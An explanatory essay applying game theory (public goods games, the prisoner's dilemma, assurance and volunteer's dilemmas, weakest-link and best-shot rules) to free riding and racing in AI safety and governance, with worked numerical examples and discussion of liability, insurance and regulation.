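# Free riding and wasteful competition in the governance of advanced technologies: what game theory shows and where it stops

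## What free riding is, and the simplest game that shows it

Free riding means benefiting from a good that others provide while contributing nothing, or less than one's share. A captain who steers by a lighthouse and pays nothing towards it is free riding, and so is a company that builds its product on free software and never helps to maintain that software. One free rider does little damage, but when everyone has the same reason to hold back, the good may be smaller than all of them would like, or may never exist.

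Competition can cause the opposite problem to free riding. When several parties compete for a prize that only some can win, each has a reason to spend more than they would if they all decided together. "Systemic waste" is a convenient name for the excess, though the phrase has no settled technical meaning.

Both problems matter for the governance of advanced technologies, meaning the laws, agreements and company policies that steer how people build and use them. Artificial intelligence is the most prominent case now. A company that works out how to make AI models safer and publishes the method helps rivals that paid nothing for the work. The same company may rush out its next model to avoid losing customers to a rival.

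Neither choice requires bad motives, which is one reason to study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with a puzzle, drawn from Plato, about soldiers waiting for an attack. Each soldier reasons that his own stand will hardly affect the outcome and that he is safer running. If they all reason this way, even brave soldiers can flee, though each would have preferred that all stand and fight.

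### The basic terms

A game is any situation in which a player can do as well as possible only by anticipating what other players will do. A player can be a person, a firm or a country. Two AI companies choosing their release dates are in a game, but a company choosing how to cool its data centre is not, because the weather does not depend on the company's plans.

A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome by how well it serves one player's aims. Suppose a developer would most like to launch before its rival, next most like to launch on the same day, and least like to launch second. Payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 describe those preferences. So do 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000, because only the order counts. A player's aims can include the good of others, so if a developer cares about public safety, its payoffs reflect that.

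A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If all phone makers use the same charging plug, a maker that switches alone loses customers, so the common plug is an equilibrium even if it is badly designed.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the person acting does not take into account. For example, a manufacturer saves a little money by shipping internet cameras with a weak default password, and criminals hijack the cameras to attack strangers.

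A public good is one that people cannot easily keep others from enjoying, and that one person's use does not reduce for the rest. A method for testing AI models has both properties once someone has posted it online. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, required only the first, that nobody can feasibly withhold the good from other members of the group. A good can have one property without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the examples of fish in the sea and a theatre performance. Anyone can fish in the sea, but one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others. Many people can enjoy a performance at once, but the theatre can turn away anyone without a ticket. Software behind a paid login is like the theatre performance.

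A commons is a resource open to many users. The radio band that Wi-Fi uses is a fairly pure example, because anyone may transmit on it and every transmission leaves a little less room for nearby users. People also use the terms "technological commons" and "safety commons" for shared software, knowledge or protection. Somebody has to maintain these, although use does not wear them out as grazing does a field.

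### When contributing does not pay

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group is likely to have a free-riding problem when three conditions hold: what each member gets depends mainly on how much the others contribute, a member is likely to lose more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others decide.

Suppose a hundred companies rely on the same small, free encryption library. Having an engineer maintain it for a month would cost any one company more than the slight gain in safety is worth to that company. Whether the library is sound depends on the other ninety-nine, which will hardly notice what one company does. Each company can therefore reason that it will benefit anyway if the others maintain the library, and that its own month of work won't be enough if they don't, so it keeps its engineer on other work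 in both cases.

Perhaps a dozen companies will maintain the library while the rest use it without contributing, so that some maintenance gets done, but less than there should be. Or perhaps nobody will maintain it and it will decay. This second outcome is worse. It is also a free rider problem, although there are no free riders, because nobody contributes anything for others to ride on.

Contributing can also mean either giving up resources, such as money, staff or computing power, or restraining oneself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, gives an example of contributing resources, in which AI labs would collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for restraint in September 2026. He proposed "pacing the frontier", which means developing AI more slowly than one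 could so that safety work can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and examine when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

When cooperating means holding back, the free rider is the person who acts while everyone else refrains. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had described the temptation by 1916, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. He argued that if all but one person hold back, the community loses very little, while the one who acts gains far more than his own share of that loss.

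### Four developers and a shared pot

The simplest model of all this is the public goods game. Suppose four AI developers hold 10 units of resources each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, how much to put into a common pot for safety research. The research is worth twice what they put in, and the four share that value equally. A developer that contributes *c*, when all four together contribute *C*, ends with

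10 − *c* + (2 × *C*) ÷ 4.

If all four developers contribute everything, the pot of 40 doubles to 80 and each receives 20. If none contributes, each keeps its 10. If three contribute and one does not, the pot of 30 doubles to 60 and each of the four receives 15. The three contributors end with 15, and the free rider ends with 25 because it also kept its original 10.

Here is the whole game as one developer faces it, assuming that everyone contributes either all or nothing:

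| How many of the other three contribute | Payoff from contributing 10 | Payoff from contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| One | 10 | 15 |
| Two | 15 | 20 |
| All three | 20 | 25 |

The right-hand figure is 5 higher in every row because each unit put into the pot becomes two units, of which the contributor gets back only half a unit. Players therefore lose half of whatever they contribute, or 5 if they contribute all 10, no matter what the others do. So contributing nothing is the best reply to everything the others might do, and the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which all four keep their money.

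For the group, however, each developer that contributes its 10 raises the total by 10, so the total rises from 40 when nobody contributes to 80 when all four do. In equilibrium nobody contributes, and the group ends up with half of what it could have had.

The same problem arises with any multiplier above 1 and below the number of players, not only with doubling. If the multiplier is under 1, the pot destroys value and nobody should contribute. With a multiplier of 5, each unit would return 1.25 to its contributor, so four purely selfish developers would all contribute in full.

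The number of developers can also affect the temptation to free ride. With forty developers and the same doubling, each unit returns only 0.05 to its contributor, so contributing 10 loses 9.5, although full cooperation would still leave everyone with 20. This result depends on dividing the pot equally, however, and a true public good is not divided. A published safety method can be as useful to each of forty readers as to each of four. In that case, adding developers raises the total value of cooperation without changing the private temptation to free ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts an argument by Brennan and Brooks that the temptation nonetheless grows with the number of contributors. If the first safety study is worth more than the tenth, each extra study by others makes one's own less worth funding.

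When people play this game for money in laboratories, most contribute something, though the table predicts they won't, and they contribute less as the rounds go by and they see others holding back. They contribute partly out of decency and partly out of concern for their reputation. But many people also hate to be the "sucker" on whom others free ride, and will hold back for that reason even when contributing would benefit them. It is hard to say how far these findings apply to companies, which answer to investors but also have staff with consciences and a public reputation to protect.

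The reasoning is much older than the game. David Hume observed in his *Treatise* (1739–40) that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project fails if he drops out. But a thousand people, he wrote in the section *Of the origin of government*, will hardly manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the others. Olson turned this observation into a general theory in 1965, rejecting the common assumption that groups act on their shared interests. Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the example of the overgrazed pasture famous.

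Olson predicted that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for the group. In small groups he expected some voluntary action, though less than would be best for the group. This exception bears on AI because there are few companies at the frontier. In the four-developer game, no developer contributes, because every unit of safety research brings the same return. If the first few units were worth more to a single developer than they cost, that developer would pay for them alone, and there would be some safety research, but too little.

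### The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons

Two well-known models have the same logic. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers a deal to each of two suspects held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence on a minor charge. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first well-known experiment with these payoffs in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners.

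A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does best as the only one who doesn't cooperate, second best when everyone cooperates, third best when no one does, and worst as the only one who cooperates. In the four-developer game those payoffs are 25, 20, 10 and 5, so it is a prisoner's dilemma with four players.

The dilemma can arise even when players are unselfish and well informed. Players with any aims, including admirable ones, face it if their aims rank the outcomes this way. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that not cooperating is better, so in a single round, a developer that learned exactly what its rivals were about to do would still keep its money.

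In some free rider problems, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a person's best choice depends on what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding gives the example of policing. With millions of taxpayers, each may be tempted not to pay, but with no police at all the same person might gladly join a neighbourhood patrol. The best choice also depends on others in the assurance game, where each player wants to cooperate if the rest will, and in the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough and each player hopes it will be someone else.

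In the tragedy of the commons, the problem is a lack of restraint. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides whether to add one more animal. The herdsman receives all the proceeds from the animal, which Hardin put at nearly +1, but he shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herdsmen, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and the others do the same until the pasture is ruined.

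Taken literally, a gain of 1 against total damage of 1 leaves the group no worse off, so the damage must exceed the gain for there to be a tragedy. Suppose each extra animal earns its owner 1 and does 2 units of harm, shared equally among four herdsmen. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.5, so he adds the animal. When all four do this, each gains 1 and loses 2. This is the public goods game with the signs reversed, since the herdsman does something that harms the group rather than declining to help it, as the developer did.

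The four-developer game differs from the pasture in that the group does best when everyone contributes everything. Herdsmen do best with moderate use, because a pasture with no animals on it feeds nobody. A rule that forced total restraint would therefore go too far. A technology with large benefits is probably like the pasture in this way. Hardin's conclusion that freedom in a commons "brings ruin to all" was too strong as a prediction. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that had kept shared resources going without state regulation or private ownership.

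### Too little of one thing, too much of another

Free riding and wasteful competition both involve externalities, which are effects on others that people don't count when deciding what to do. Contributors to a public good don't count the benefit to others, so they do too little. Competitors for a prize don't count the harm to their rivals' chances, so they do too much. For example, if two companies with even chances of winning a contract both double what they spend on pursuing it, their chances remain even and the extra money is wasted. Each had a reason to spend more, because doing so would have shifted the odds in its favor if the other had not done the same.

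The line between the two errors depends partly on how one describes them. One could call every excess of competition a shortage of restraint, which would make overspending a form of free riding on whoever holds back. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a contest in which rivals cancel out one another's efforts is wasteful even if it endangers nobody and depletes nothing.

AI developers may well make both errors at once, spending too little on safety research that would protect everyone and too much on being first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons labs go too fast: they compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing labs complete in 18 months the development that would take 69 months under a common rule.

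"Too much" and "too little" are judged by the interests of a particular group, which may not include everyone who matters. One of Olson's main examples is a competitive industry in which every firm expands its output, the price falls, and all the firms earn less than they could have. This is a failure to cooperate for the firms, but their customers get cheaper goods. Olson noted that a tariff can likewise be a public good for the industry that lobbies for it and a loss for its customers. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could reduce a danger that everybody shares, or it could protect their profits, and nobody can tell which from the developers' payoffs alone.

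## Whether the safety of AI is a public good

In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Nobody had the power to enforce such a pause. In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* (2023), the philosopher Tim Juvshik explained that good intentions would not be enough, because a company that paused would lose ground to rivals that carried on, and those rivals would later share in whatever safety the pause had produced. Juvshik concluded that governments need rules backed by penalties such as fines and, in extreme cases, laboratory lockdowns and criminal charges.

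Many arguments for regulating AI take this form. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Safety work by one developer protects people who did not pay for it.
2. The developer bears the cost of that work.
3. Customers, courts and insurers do not repay enough of the cost.
4. So each developer does too little.
5. So governments must regulate.

If premises 1, 2 and 3 are true, a company that cares only about profit will do too little about safety, for the same reason that nobody pays into the shared pot in the four-developer game. Real companies may do more, because they employ people who don't want to hurt anyone. This leaves open whether the premises are true, and whether a shortfall of safety is a reason for regulation in particular.

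Most commercial AI is what economists call a "club good", like the theatre performance that only ticket holders can see, because AI companies can cut off anyone who stops paying. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) puts streaming services and toll roads in the same group. Juvshik calls AI itself a public good and compares it to a subway, which everyone wants and each person would rather not pay for. The comparison is a little off, since a subway has turnstiles to keep out people who don't pay, and a packed train has no room for another passenger. Juvshik's argument works better for the safety of AI, though people use the word "safety" for several kinds of work.

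### Four kinds of safety work

The two tests for a public good give different answers for different kinds of safety work:

| Kind of work | Can the developer keep others from benefiting? | Does use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the product reliable | Customers of rivals, yes; bystanders, no | Hardly |
| Publishing safety research | Only until publication | No, except for tests whose answers leak |
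| Preventing theft and misuse | No | No |
| Holding back development | No | No |

Reliability is mostly a feature of the product. A travel agency that pays for a careful chatbot gets one that describes its cancellation terms correctly, while an agency that buys a cheaper one does not. But unreliable products can also hurt people who didn't buy them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 cars in 2018. Such a fault could endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. Likewise, a biased program for assessing defendants before trial is more likely to harm the defendants than the courts that buy it.

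Published research comes closest to the textbook case of a public good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the idea to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. Regulators, customers and rival labs can all rely on the same good benchmark, so whoever builds it captures only part of its value. The expense also recurs, because a benchmark that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them and has to be replaced. Use can make a benchmark less reliable too. If its questions get into a model's training data, the model's score is misleading, a problem that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) discusses.

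A developer has a selfish reason to guard its models against theft, since they are expensive to train and a thief would get them for free. It has less reason to consider the harm the thief might then do to other people. Misuse by paying customers is an even harder problem, because a refusal usually protects someone other than the customer. If a model declines to help with a cyberattack, the intended victim may never hear of it, and the company cannot charge them for the protection. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018 for a similar reason. As Askell and colleagues explain, safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they bring in if it is not liable for the misuse and no law requires the safeguards.

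Restraint meets both conditions for a public good, since a company that delays a dangerous model lowers the risk for everyone, including its rivals. How much it lowers the risk depends on what other companies do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk depends on how far the leading company has advanced ahead of safety work, so one company's slowdown helps little if another takes the lead.

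Some people may not welcome the delay, either. In economics, a "good" is anything that satisfies somebody's desire, so it can still be unwelcome to others. Anomaly (2015), in *Public goods and government action*, gives the example of a public park, which is a nuisance to people with pollen allergies. When some people lose, providing the good starts to look more like redistribution than mutual benefit. A patient waiting for a treatment that faster AI development might have produced could reasonably see a pause this way.

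The premise that safety work protects people who did not contribute to it therefore holds well for research, protection against misuse and restraint. It is only partly true for reliability, which is the kind of safety that companies have most reason to sell.

### Who pays developers back

The premise that the developer bears the cost needs less argument. Careful developers pay for better data, more testing and studies of social impact. They may also turn down business, and they lose time. Askell and colleagues consider the delay especially harmful to a developer if being first to market is valuable, which they note isn't always the case. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. Some safety work also recovers part of its cost, because a model that makes fewer errors is a better product.

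Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, considered the three usual incentives for making products safe. Customers can refuse to buy unsafe products or pay less for them, courts can make companies compensate people they harm, and governments can set rules. Each incentive seemed weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot judge the safety of a neural network, just as they cannot judge that of aviation software, and waiting to see what goes wrong is dangerous if the first failure could be a disaster. Courts struggle with harms spread thinly over millions of people, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and future generations cannot sue. Regulators may not understand the technology, and companies can move to countries with laxer rules.

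This was written in 2019, when little regulation was aimed at AI. The European Union has since passed an AI Act, but the underlying complaint remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes weak incentives where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, such as harms to people whose likeness is used in fake intimate images. It also finds little evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

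Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and market pressure have made established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. If this is right, the shortfall in AI safety is due as much to missing institutions as to the nature of safety, and it could shrink as courts, insurers and customers learn.

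It probably won't shrink evenly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product, so the market provides some of the incentive for safety that courts would otherwise have to provide. That incentive can even be too strong, since firms selling near-identical products may overspend on safety to win one another's customers. Third parties have no purchases to withhold, so the incentive to protect them has to come from the courts.

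Courts also can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that each year to remove the risk. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from industries that risk environmental damage.

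Insurance could help if the law required it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that premiums make companies pay regularly for the risk of a remote catastrophe, and that they can lower those premiums by taking more care. Without a legal requirement, no company would buy the cover, because most of the losses would fall on others. There may also be no insurer able to pay for the very largest losses.

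### One model provider and several competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how far the market might go in rewarding reliability. It models a supply chain in which one provider rents its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency damages its reputation or pays a fine, but the provider is not directly harmed.

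The game has four stages. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee. Each agency then decides how much further safety training to do for itself, and finally the agencies compete for customers. With convenient values for two of Tsoy's constants, an agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + √*n*).

Here *n* is the number of training examples the provider collects and *k* is the number the agency adds. The square root reflects that the provider's general examples fit the agency's business less well than the agency's own. The constant *a* is what a sale would cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how much accidents add to that cost.

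Each agency aims for a certain level of safety, *k* + √*n*, and collects whatever examples it still needs beyond the provider's. That level tends to be higher than the one that would maximise the whole industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes some of those sales from its rivals. Suppose there are four agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means interchangeable). By Tsoy's formulas, half of what one agency gains by cutting its costs comes from the other three's profits. Each agency counts its whole gain, including that half, so it aims for a level of safety about 41% above the most profitable one for the industry.

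This is overspending in a contest, but customers benefit from the lower costs. If customers' gains count as well as profits, the same four agencies aim about 6% too low. If their services are more similar, at 0.8 on the scale, they aim too high even by this standard.

The provider's position is different because its training helps every agency at once. Suppose each of four agencies wants a safety level of 100, an example costs the provider 1, and one of an agency's own examples costs 20. The provider and each agency have equal bargaining power, and the agencies pay a flat subscription. The provider will then collect 400 examples, which do as much for each agency as 20 of its own, and each agency will add 80 more. One more example from the provider would cost 1 and save the agencies a total of 2. But the provider would get only half of that saving back in fees, which just covers its cost,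 so it has no reason to collect more.

The total cost would be lowest if the provider collected 1,600 examples, worth 40 to each agency, and each agency added 60. It would then fall from 6,800 to 6,400. The agencies would be willing to pay the provider to collect that many, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has decided how much to invest.

As long as the agencies make up for the provider's underinvestment with their own training, the chatbots are just as safe, but money is wasted because four companies do separately what one could have done for all. If the agencies do no training of their own, underinvestment makes the chatbots less safe. Even then, Tsoy says only that the provider "may" invest too little, because agencies in fierce competition will pay more for a safe model, and this can offset what the provider loses in bargaining.

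Making the provider liable for accidents may not increase investment. If a court moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and everyone invests as before. Adding new liability does increase investment, provided that training can prevent most of the accidents.

Tsoy's model therefore counts against the blanket claim that the market fails to reward safety, but only for the kind of safety that least resembles a public good. Tsoy sets catastrophic risks aside and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The firms in the model lose from accidents because their reputations suffer. Their losses do not include the harm to a stranger whom a criminal defrauds with the help of a firm's AI.

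### From a shortfall to a remedy

Even if developers do too little of some kind of safety work, it doesn't yet follow that governments should regulate them. Juvshik is more careful here than the five-step version, writing that regulation is "often the only alternative" when trust and goodwill are not enough. But people pay for public goods in many other ways. Advertisements pay for broadcasts that anyone can receive. Econlib's *Public Goods* gives the example of a shopping mall, which provides lighting and security to everyone who walks in and recovers the cost from what the shops sell. Tsoy's provider does much the same by including safety training in a subscription.

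Anomaly lists seven questions to ask before a government supplies a public good, including whether the benefits exceed the costs, whether people share both fairly, whether the government would do the job better than the market, and whether it would be acting paternalistically. Economics alone cannot answer all of these. Even how much people want the good is hard to measure, because nobody buys it by the unit. Surveys are an unreliable substitute. In one that Anomaly cites, some people said they would pay more to preserve each of three wilderness areas than to preserve all three together. Estimates of what the public would pay for AI safety research probably deserve similar caution.

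The obvious way to get more research and data is to pay for them. Chan and colleagues propose a national "data trust", a public body that would collect text from the internet and human workers' ratings of AI answers, and license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue. The trust would also pay for "safety-enhancing" data, such as people's judgments of which answers are harmless. Such data are expensive to collect, and a developer that spends months on them may lose customers to one that doesn't. The trust would therefore give them away, which would also let outsiders check them for faults.

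Chan and colleagues saw a weakness in the plan in 2023. The trust could demand a share of revenue only while developers needed its data, and models were already starting to produce training data for other models. A government that wanted safety data to be public could still pay for it out of taxes, without the rest of the scheme.

Another proposal, from *Position* (2025), is a law requiring frontier labs to release small "analogs" of their large models, so that independent researchers can use them to develop safety methods that also work on the large models. The paper estimates that this would cost a lab little more than one extra training run. The estimate leaves out what rivals might learn from the small model, which is presumably a lab's main worry.

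Tsoy compares remedies for the supply chain. Minimum safety standards and fines raise investment but cut profits, and if they are strict enough, the agencies may give up on AI or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense, though the government can recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. All this assumes perfect enforcement. In a related model by other researchers, weak rules can make products less safe.

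The best remedy therefore depends on what is missing. Customers who cannot judge a chatbot's reliability may need only honest test results. Third parties at risk of harm need courts, or compulsory insurance where the damage could exceed the company's assets. Restraint is the hardest to secure with a subsidy, because a company that accepts one and slows down may still fall behind its rivals. The argument for an enforceable rule is therefore strongest for restraint. Juvshik had a pause in mind, but he recognized that companies in other countries could free ride on one country's rules.

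### The "global public good" label

Some people conclude that safety should be an international project. In September 2024, AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called on the world to recognise AI safety as a "global public good", a term usually applied to things like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. The Oxford paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers what the label adds.

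According to the paper, calling AI safety a public good is useful because it gives governments a reason to spend money on safety and to coordinate with one another, and there are precedents in public health and climate policy. The label also draws attention to the possibility that a powerful state might pay for safety out of self-interest and protect everyone else as a by-product. But the paper recommends no particular policy, and much of it is about how the label can mislead.

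One difficulty is that people apply the term "public good" to different things. The scientists in Venice meant technical safeguards and ways to verify them. In another declaration from the same month, the term refers to scientific knowledge about AI, and in a Chinese report it refers to the ability to govern AI. Blomquist and colleagues suggest separating the good itself from the means of producing it. If AI is safe, everyone benefits. But the computing power, money and experts that safety research requires are scarce, and whoever has them can keep others from using them. Calling safety a public good does not make these resources available to a country that lacks them.

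Safety work can also be hard to separate from work that makes AI more powerful. Incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to share without revealing much else, but better methods for understanding what happens inside a model may help people both supervise it and build a stronger one. A government that fears a rival's AI more than it fears accidents will hesitate to publish such methods, even if everyone would benefit from the added safety. Companies may also describe ordinary product improvements as safety work to gain credit or funding.

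Calling AI safety a public good can make free riding worse. Companies may do less safety research if they are expected to pay for it and then give it away. Poorer countries worry that rules made in the name of everyone's safety could slow their own use of AI. A similar complaint in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not the same ones.

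Perhaps the most serious problem is that when everyone shares a duty, no one in particular may seem responsible for it. A few companies and governments develop the most advanced AI, and Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling its safety a global good dilutes these developers' responsibility for it. But particular parties can still be responsible for something that is a public good in the economic sense. Clean air is a public good, and a government can still order a factory owner to fit a filter.

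## How contributions combine, and which game results

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that in many important cases contributions to a public good don't simply add up, although economists had traditionally assumed they did. Chimney filters do add up, since each one makes the air a little cleaner whatever the other factories do. But a village that builds its stretch of a sea dyke high gains nothing if the next village leaves a gap. With a vaccine, one laboratory that succeeds may be enough for everyone.

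The economist Hal Varian later applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which illustrates three rules with the walls of a city. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the builders' combined work, total effort counts. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb it at the lowest point, the weakest link counts. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the best effort counts (economists usually say "best shot").

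AI safety has examples of each. Hours spent checking a shared program add up. If five companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded one. One good method for testing models can serve everybody once it is published. Many real cases are mixtures. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats the weakest link and the best shot as the two ends of a range, with milder versions in between.

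The rule matters because it changes what each party wants to do, given what the others do. Suppose two companies each decide whether to make an effort that costs 1. One company then ends with:

| How efforts combine | Both act | It acts alone | Only the other acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total: each effort brings both companies 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Weakest link: each gets 3 if both act | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
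| Best effort: each gets 4 if anyone acts | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The total-effort row is the shared pot again with two players, and so a prisoner's dilemma. The other two rows are different games.

### Who does the work

Companies can usually choose how much effort to put in, and the first days of work on a program tend to help more than later ones. Varian's model allows for both. Suppose a bank and a small software firm rely on the same code library. If they spend *X* days a year on it between them, security failures cost the bank 900 ÷ *X* and the firm 100 ÷ *X*. A day's work costs the bank 4 and the firm 1.

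On its own, the bank would spend 15 days and the firm 10. When their efforts add up, the bank still works 15 days and the firm does nothing, because a sixteenth day would save the firm about 0.4 and cost it 1. Varian shows that whenever efforts add up, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and everyone else free rides.

The bank's 15 days of work are too few, since the two companies would do best together with about 32. It would also be cheaper for the firm to do the work, because its staff cost a quarter as much as the bank's. If the firm did 32 days, the combined cost of work and failures would fall from about 127 to 63. Varian's remedy is to fine whoever could prevent a failure most cheaply, with the fine equal to the others' losses. The firm would then have to count the bank's losses as well as its own, and would choose to do the 32 days itself.

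The order of decisions matters too. If the bank can commit first, it will refuse to do any work, knowing that the firm will then put in 10 days to protect itself. The bank saves more in staff costs than it loses to the additional failures. The library gets 10 days of work instead of 15. Varian therefore advises anyone who wants the most security to have the party with less at stake decide first.

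Now suppose that the two companies look after different parts of the library, and attackers will come in through whichever part has had less work. Neither company gains by working longer than the other. The firm will match the bank up to 10 days and no further, so any equal number of days up to 10 is an equilibrium. Varian expects the companies to settle on 10, which both prefer to anything lower. The party with the least to gain relative to its costs therefore sets the level for everyone. The bank can't make the library safer by working longer itself, though it could pay the firm to do more.

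If all parties are alike, the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule is also the best outcome for the group, however many parties there are. Nobody can free ride, because a party that does less gets less protection.

Under the best-effort rule, the two companies work on rival versions of the library and everyone uses the better one. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort, with the keenest party doing all the work. That seems to overlook that the bank cannot add to the firm's work. If the firm has already put in 10 days, the bank has to start from nothing. Fifteen days of its own would cost 60 and save it only 30, so it uses the firm's version instead. There are then two equilibria, one in which the bank does the work and one in which the firm does, and each company prefers the one in which the other does the work.

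Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on participants who chose one after another. As the theory implies, participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This may partly explain why economists find less free riding than they once expected, since many real public goods are not simple sums of individual contributions.

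### The assurance game

In the weakest-link row of the table, a company that expects the other to act prefers to act too, because 2 is better than 0. If it expects the other to do nothing, it prefers to do nothing, because 0 is better than −1. So there are two equilibria: both companies act, or neither does. (There is a third, in which each acts with probability one third, but the slightest change in expectations upsets it.) A game of this kind is called an assurance game. Both companies prefer the equilibrium in which both act, and only doubt about each other can keep them from it.

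When many parties must all act, a little doubt about each one can be enough to stop them. With two companies, acting is worthwhile if the other is more than one-third likely to act. Now suppose that ten companies must all act before any of them gets its 3. If each of the other nine is 80% likely to act, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do is only 13%, so a sensible company stays out. Acting becomes worthwhile only if it thinks each of the others is at least about 89% likely to act. A group of ten well-meaning companies could therefore fail even though none of them is free riding.

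Information is more useful in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that learned its rival's plans would still not cooperate. In an assurance game, an inspection or a believable promise can be enough to lead both companies to cooperate. Moving first can also work, because once one company has cooperated, the other gets 2 if it does the same and 0 if it doesn't, so the first can expect it to follow. Varian finds the same when parties can choose any level of effort. If they move in turn, only the best of the many equilibria remains. How much inspections, promises and first moves can help therefore depends on which of the two games AI developers are in when they consider slowing down together.

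### The volunteer's dilemma

In the best-effort row, a company that expects the other to act prefers to do nothing and get 4. If it expects the other to do nothing, it prefers to act and get 3. Both companies want somebody to do the work, but each would rather the other did it. This is the volunteer's dilemma, and it gets worse as the number of possible volunteers grows.

Suppose that *n* companies use a program with a flaw that any of them could find. Looking for it costs a company *c*. If any company finds it, every company gains *b*, which is more than *c*. It is an equilibrium for exactly one company to look, since that company prefers *b* − *c* to nothing and the others have no reason to look too. But there is one such equilibrium for each company, and if the companies are alike and cannot talk, they have no way to pick one.

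The only equilibrium that treats them all alike is one in which each leaves its choice partly to chance. Let *q* be the probability that a company does nothing. A company that looks for the flaw gets *b* − *c* for certain. A company that does nothing gets *b* unless all the others do nothing too, so on average it gets *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)). A company will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good, which means that

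*q*^(*n* − 1) = *c* ÷ *b*.

The probability that all *n* companies do nothing is *q*^*n*, or

(*c* ÷ *b*)^(*n* ÷ (*n* − 1)).

If the work costs a quarter of what it is worth to each company, two companies will both neglect it about 6% of the time. Ten companies will all neglect it about 21% of the time, although any of them would gain by doing it alone. Adding more companies pushes the figure towards 25%. Neglect becomes more common because each company does the work with a probability of 75% when there are two companies, but only 14% when there are ten.

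The opposite failure, duplicated work, also happens. With ten companies, there is a 43% chance that two or more do the same work, in which case all but one of them waste their money. On average, a company ends up with *b* − *c*, the same as if it were the only user and did the job itself, so it gains nothing from having nine others who could help.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, similarly argues that assigning two or more people to a task that any one of them could do can make an organisation's system less reliable, because each relies on the others. The extra people are meant to make the system safer.

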